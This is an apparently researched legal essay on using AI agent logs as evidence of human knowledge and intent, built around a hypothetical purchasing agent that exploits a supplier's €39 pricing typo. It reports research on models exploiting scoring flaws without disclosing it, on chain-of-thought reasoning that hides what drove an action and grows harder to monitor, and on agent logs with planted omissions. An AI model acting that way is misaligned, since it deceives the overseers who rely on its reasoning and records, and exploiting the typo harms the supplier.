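According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), online services often log an agent's action exactly as if the user had carried it out. The paper proposes a credential that names both the user and the agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording the whole chain of delegation, because one agent may pass its task to another. If the log names only the last agent, nobody can trace the action to the person who started it.

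A plain list of actions leaves some legal questions open. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes a company where one program is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and another is allowed to send messages to traders. To find out whether inside information reached the traders, an investigator needs a record of where the message's contents came from. Similarly, a log entry showing that a program placed an order at two in the morning doesn't show whether anyone had the authority and the time to stop it.

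### An order at a hundredth of the price

Suppose a hotel group uses a software agent to buy kitchen equipment. On 20 March, an employee of an online supplier lists a €3,900 coffee machine at €39, and the program orders 40 of them overnight. The supplier refuses to deliver. The price is plainly a mistake, but under a rule that requires actual knowledge, the supplier has to prove that someone at the hotel group knew. The hotel group's records contain these entries:

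| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 February | The purchasing manager authorises the program to buy equipment for up to €5,000 per order. |
| 3 February | A developer employed by the group adds an instruction: "If a price looks like a typing error, order before the seller corrects it." |
| 9 March | The program orders 50 toasters at €4 instead of €400, and the system sends an alert about the price. |
| 9 March | An operator opens the alert and writes: "Seller's typo again. Leave it running." |
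| 20 March | The program orders 40 coffee machines at €39. |

The purchase can be attributed to the hotel group because the manager's authorisation and the order of 20 March show that the manager deployed the program to buy equipment and that it stayed within its limit. Gervais and Nay locate the intent needed for an automated contract in the decision to deploy the system, which the authorisation records. The authorisation is not evidence that anyone knew about the supplier's mistake.

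The developer's instruction is evidence of his purpose. He expected sellers to make typing errors and told the program to take advantage of them, which is what Quoine accused Maxime Boonen of doing. If he had written only "buy at the lowest listed price", the entry would show that he wanted cheap equipment. The record also identifies him, so a court can hear his explanation, for example, that he wrote the line for a test and forgot to remove it.

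The operator's note is the best evidence of knowledge. She learned of the pattern on 9 March and let the program continue. The majority in *Quoine* considered what the person running a program knew up to the moment of the contract. She had not heard of the coffee machines, but she knew what kind of mistake the program was exploiting. If monitoring purchases was her job, agency law would normally impute her knowledge to the hotel group.

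If the alert had arrived and nobody had opened it, the hotel group would, like Christopher Sulyma, have had constructive knowledge at most. If the operator had closed 200 alerts with one click, the log would show that someone using her account closed them, but not that she read this one. A note reading "clearance sale?" would suggest that she thought the price was genuine. If the software versions showed that the vendor had replaced the model on 15 March, she could say that she had no reason to expect the new one to behave like the old one, though the developer's instruction would weaken that argument.

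Approvals have the same limits as closed alerts. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a program that emails a document to a press address after someone clicks to confirm in its chat window. The log shows that the click came from a particular user's account, but not what that user understood or intended. The click also does not satisfy the firm's policy, which requires a separate approval naming the recipient and the document.

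### Signed logs with missing entries

Companies can protect a log with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the previous one. Changing an entry later breaks the chain. A digital signature shows who supplied the entries. But neither can reveal an event that the program never recorded. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by a software agent's own system. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside that system detected all 28.

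Zhao therefore recommends a second record from a source that the program and its operators do not control, such as a mail server that every outgoing message must pass through. If the server shows four emails and the program's log shows three, the log may be incomplete, although a person using the same account may have sent the fourth.

In the coffee machine dispute, the supplier's server recorded the order, so the hotel group would gain little by deleting its copy. But nobody outside the group has the operator's note. Intent is generally hard to prove from logs because, although the other party usually has a trace of the action, evidence of what people knew is usually held by the side it could hurt.

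### Records that trading firms must keep

The EU's main law on investment markets, known as MiFID II, requires firms that use high-frequency trading algorithms to keep a time-ordered record of all their orders, including cancellations, and to store it for five years. Firms that trade by algorithm must also record every material change to their trading software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

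The order records supply trading statistics of the kind prosecutors used against Michael Coscia. The record of software changes can lead investigators to a programmer who can explain what the trader asked for, as Jeremiah Park did in Coscia's case. These change records are especially useful because EU rules allow transaction reports to name an algorithm, rather than a person, as responsible for an investment decision, so a report may not identify anyone whose intent a court could examine.

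American record-keeping duties depend on the market. Firms covered by the CFTC's record-keeping rules must generally keep records for five years. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to keep a record of each customer order, including any change or cancellation, for three years. A central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, also records orders for shares and options from placement to execution or cancellation.

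In 2015, the CFTC proposed that algorithmic traders preserve their source code and let the agency inspect it without a subpoena. Traders objected that this would endanger their trade secrets, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 2020.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. Under article 19, the provider (roughly, the developer) must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period, and financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial regulation requires.

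These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028 for systems built into products covered by certain EU safety laws, and also describes a grace period for some systems already on the market.

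The stand-alone category covers fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A program that screens job applicants would normally be in it, but the hotel group's purchasing program would not. Even where the Act applies, article 12 sets few requirements for a log's contents. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the log must identify the people who checked the result. For other systems, the article does not expressly require a record of who opened an alert. Janssen argues that a log could therefore satisfy the recording duty and still be useless for showing that human oversight was possible.

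Six months is also short compared with the length of most lawsuits. If a rejected job applicant first suspects discrimination a year later, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging it, including the plans a model considered and rejected. Suppose the hotel group's log contains this passage from the night of 20 March: "€39 is obviously a typo. Order now, before the seller notices." The reasoning a model writes is not always what produced its answer, so the passage may not show why the agent acted, even though it appears to admit exploiting a mistake.

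One of two relevant findings that Anthropic published in 2025 concerned how its Claude model adds 36 and 59. According to FirstPrinciples, the model's explanation may describe adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school, even though the model used a different method. Anthropic found that one part of the computation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit.

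In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a scoring flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases. If the hotel program's reasoning had not mentioned a typing error, that would be weak evidence that the error played no part.

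Written reasoning can still reveal a great deal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers often train a model on its final answers without directly supervising its reasoning, so the reasoning may contain signs of misconduct that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning was an effective way to detect misbehaviour, but warned that this might not last. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* concluded that written reasoning often correlates with a model's high-level reasoning but is not guaranteed to reflect the underlying computation.

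In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had difficulty controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which would make misconduct harder to hide. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published that November, was less reassuring. It reported that better initial training helps models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and that some later training can give them more control over what they do write. The researchers called their measures imperfect but expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

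In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, also reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than it had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). A court should therefore not assume that a new model's reasoning is as informative as an older model's.

Even an accurate chain of thought would differ from a person's confession or email. An operator who writes "I know these prices are mistakes" is describing her own belief, and a court can hold her to it or question her about it. But nobody at the hotel group wrote the program's reasoning, and the US Federal Rules of Evidence treat only a person as the maker of a statement. A court would therefore more naturally treat the reasoning as machine output and ask whether the process that produced it is reliable.

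The passage becomes evidence of the operator's knowledge if she read it before the order. An entry showing that she opened a similar passage on 9 March could matter more to the supplier than the reasoning from 20 March. The 20 March passage might still help an expert work out why the program acted as it did. If the log preserved the model version and the inputs, the expert could rerun the program with the €39 price marked as a genuine clearance offer and see whether it still ordered quickly.

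*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. This concern is well founded when investigators need to know why a program acted, but less serious when they need to know what its deployer knew. They may be able to prove the deployer's knowledge from alerts and emails, even if the model's reasoning is worthless as evidence.

### The costs of keeping records

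A complete log of a program that reads email also contains other people's private messages. EU data protection law generally prohibits companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Zhao suggests recording only the details needed to check a particular rule. In the email example, the mail server stores a fingerprint of each attachment, which is enough to prove which document the program sent. A fingerprint would not be enough for the developer's instruction or the operator's note, because the dispute there is about the words.

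Lawsuits can worsen the conflict between keeping logs and protecting privacy. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright claim against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users with no part in the lawsuit had chosen to delete. OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve conversations ended that September.

Logging also takes storage and time. Nian and colleagues tested a system that checks each action in advance and writes a tamper-evident record. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds. A hotel buying toasters would not notice that delay, but it would be serious for high-frequency traders like Coscia, whose software cancelled orders within milliseconds.

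Companies also worry that their records will help an opponent. Legal privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, so the hotel group could probably withhold from the supplier its lawyer's assessment of the toaster order. But the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. Forwarding the operator's note to a lawyer later would not make it privileged.

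The hotel group might therefore prefer that operators write no notes, but that would not make it safe, because prosecutors can prove a state of mind through circumstantial evidence or wilful blindness, according to Just Security. Wilful blindness requires deliberate avoidance, though, so it would be hard to establish against a company that never had an alert system and never suspected a problem. The better reason to keep records is that they can help the company. If the operator had switched the program off on 9 March and asked the developer to fix it, the log would be the hotel group's best evidence that it did not mean to exploit anyone.

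### Missing and destroyed records

Zhao says an auditor should report that a question cannot be decided when the record that would settle it has disappeared. A court still has to decide, and the side with the burden of proof normally loses, so without further rules the hotel group could win by deleting the operator's note.

Courts have long tried to prevent parties from gaining by withholding evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. The judge told the jury to assume that the missing stones were of the best quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

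American federal courts are now more cautious in how they respond to lost electronic records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it should have preserved for a lawsuit because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace the information. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to correct this, such as allowing evidence about the deletion. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information before telling jurors to presume it was unfavourable to that party or deciding the case against that party.

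Proving what someone knew about a program may thus require proving why someone deleted its log. If the hotel group's system automatically deletes alerts after 30 days, a judge would have to look at the people who chose that setting and whether they left it on after the supplier complained. Careless deletion, however harmful, would not justify the presumption.

A similar problem arose in Epic Games' lawsuit over Google's app store. Many of Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless someone turned on the history setting, and Google left that choice to employees even after it had a duty to preserve evidence. Judge James Donato allowed the jury to infer that the deleted messages would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found against the company in December 2023.

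Rule 37(e) does not cover a record that never existed. A firm that breaks a specific duty to keep records, such as one under MiFID II, can face a penalty for that breach even if nobody can prove why it traded as it did. Where no such duty exists, a claimant may argue that a careful company would have kept a log, but this argument supports a finding of negligence better than a finding that someone knew about the mistake.

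The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software sold from December 9, 2026, lets a court presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The claimant does not have to prove that the defendant meant to hide anything. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury, so it would not help the coffee machine supplier.

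Criminal courts are less willing to infer what missing records would have shown, because the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But destroying records can itself be a crime. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court overturned an accounting firm's conviction over the shredding of documents about its client Enron, because the jury instructions had not required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Court accepted that businesses commonly have policies for discarding documents, partly to keep information from others. A separate statute, passed in 2002 after the scandal, allows up to 20 years in prison for knowingly destroying a record with intent to obstruct a federal investigation. An employee who deleted a trading program's alerts to obstruct such an investigation could be guilty under that statute even if prosecutors never proved that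 anyone had intended the trades.
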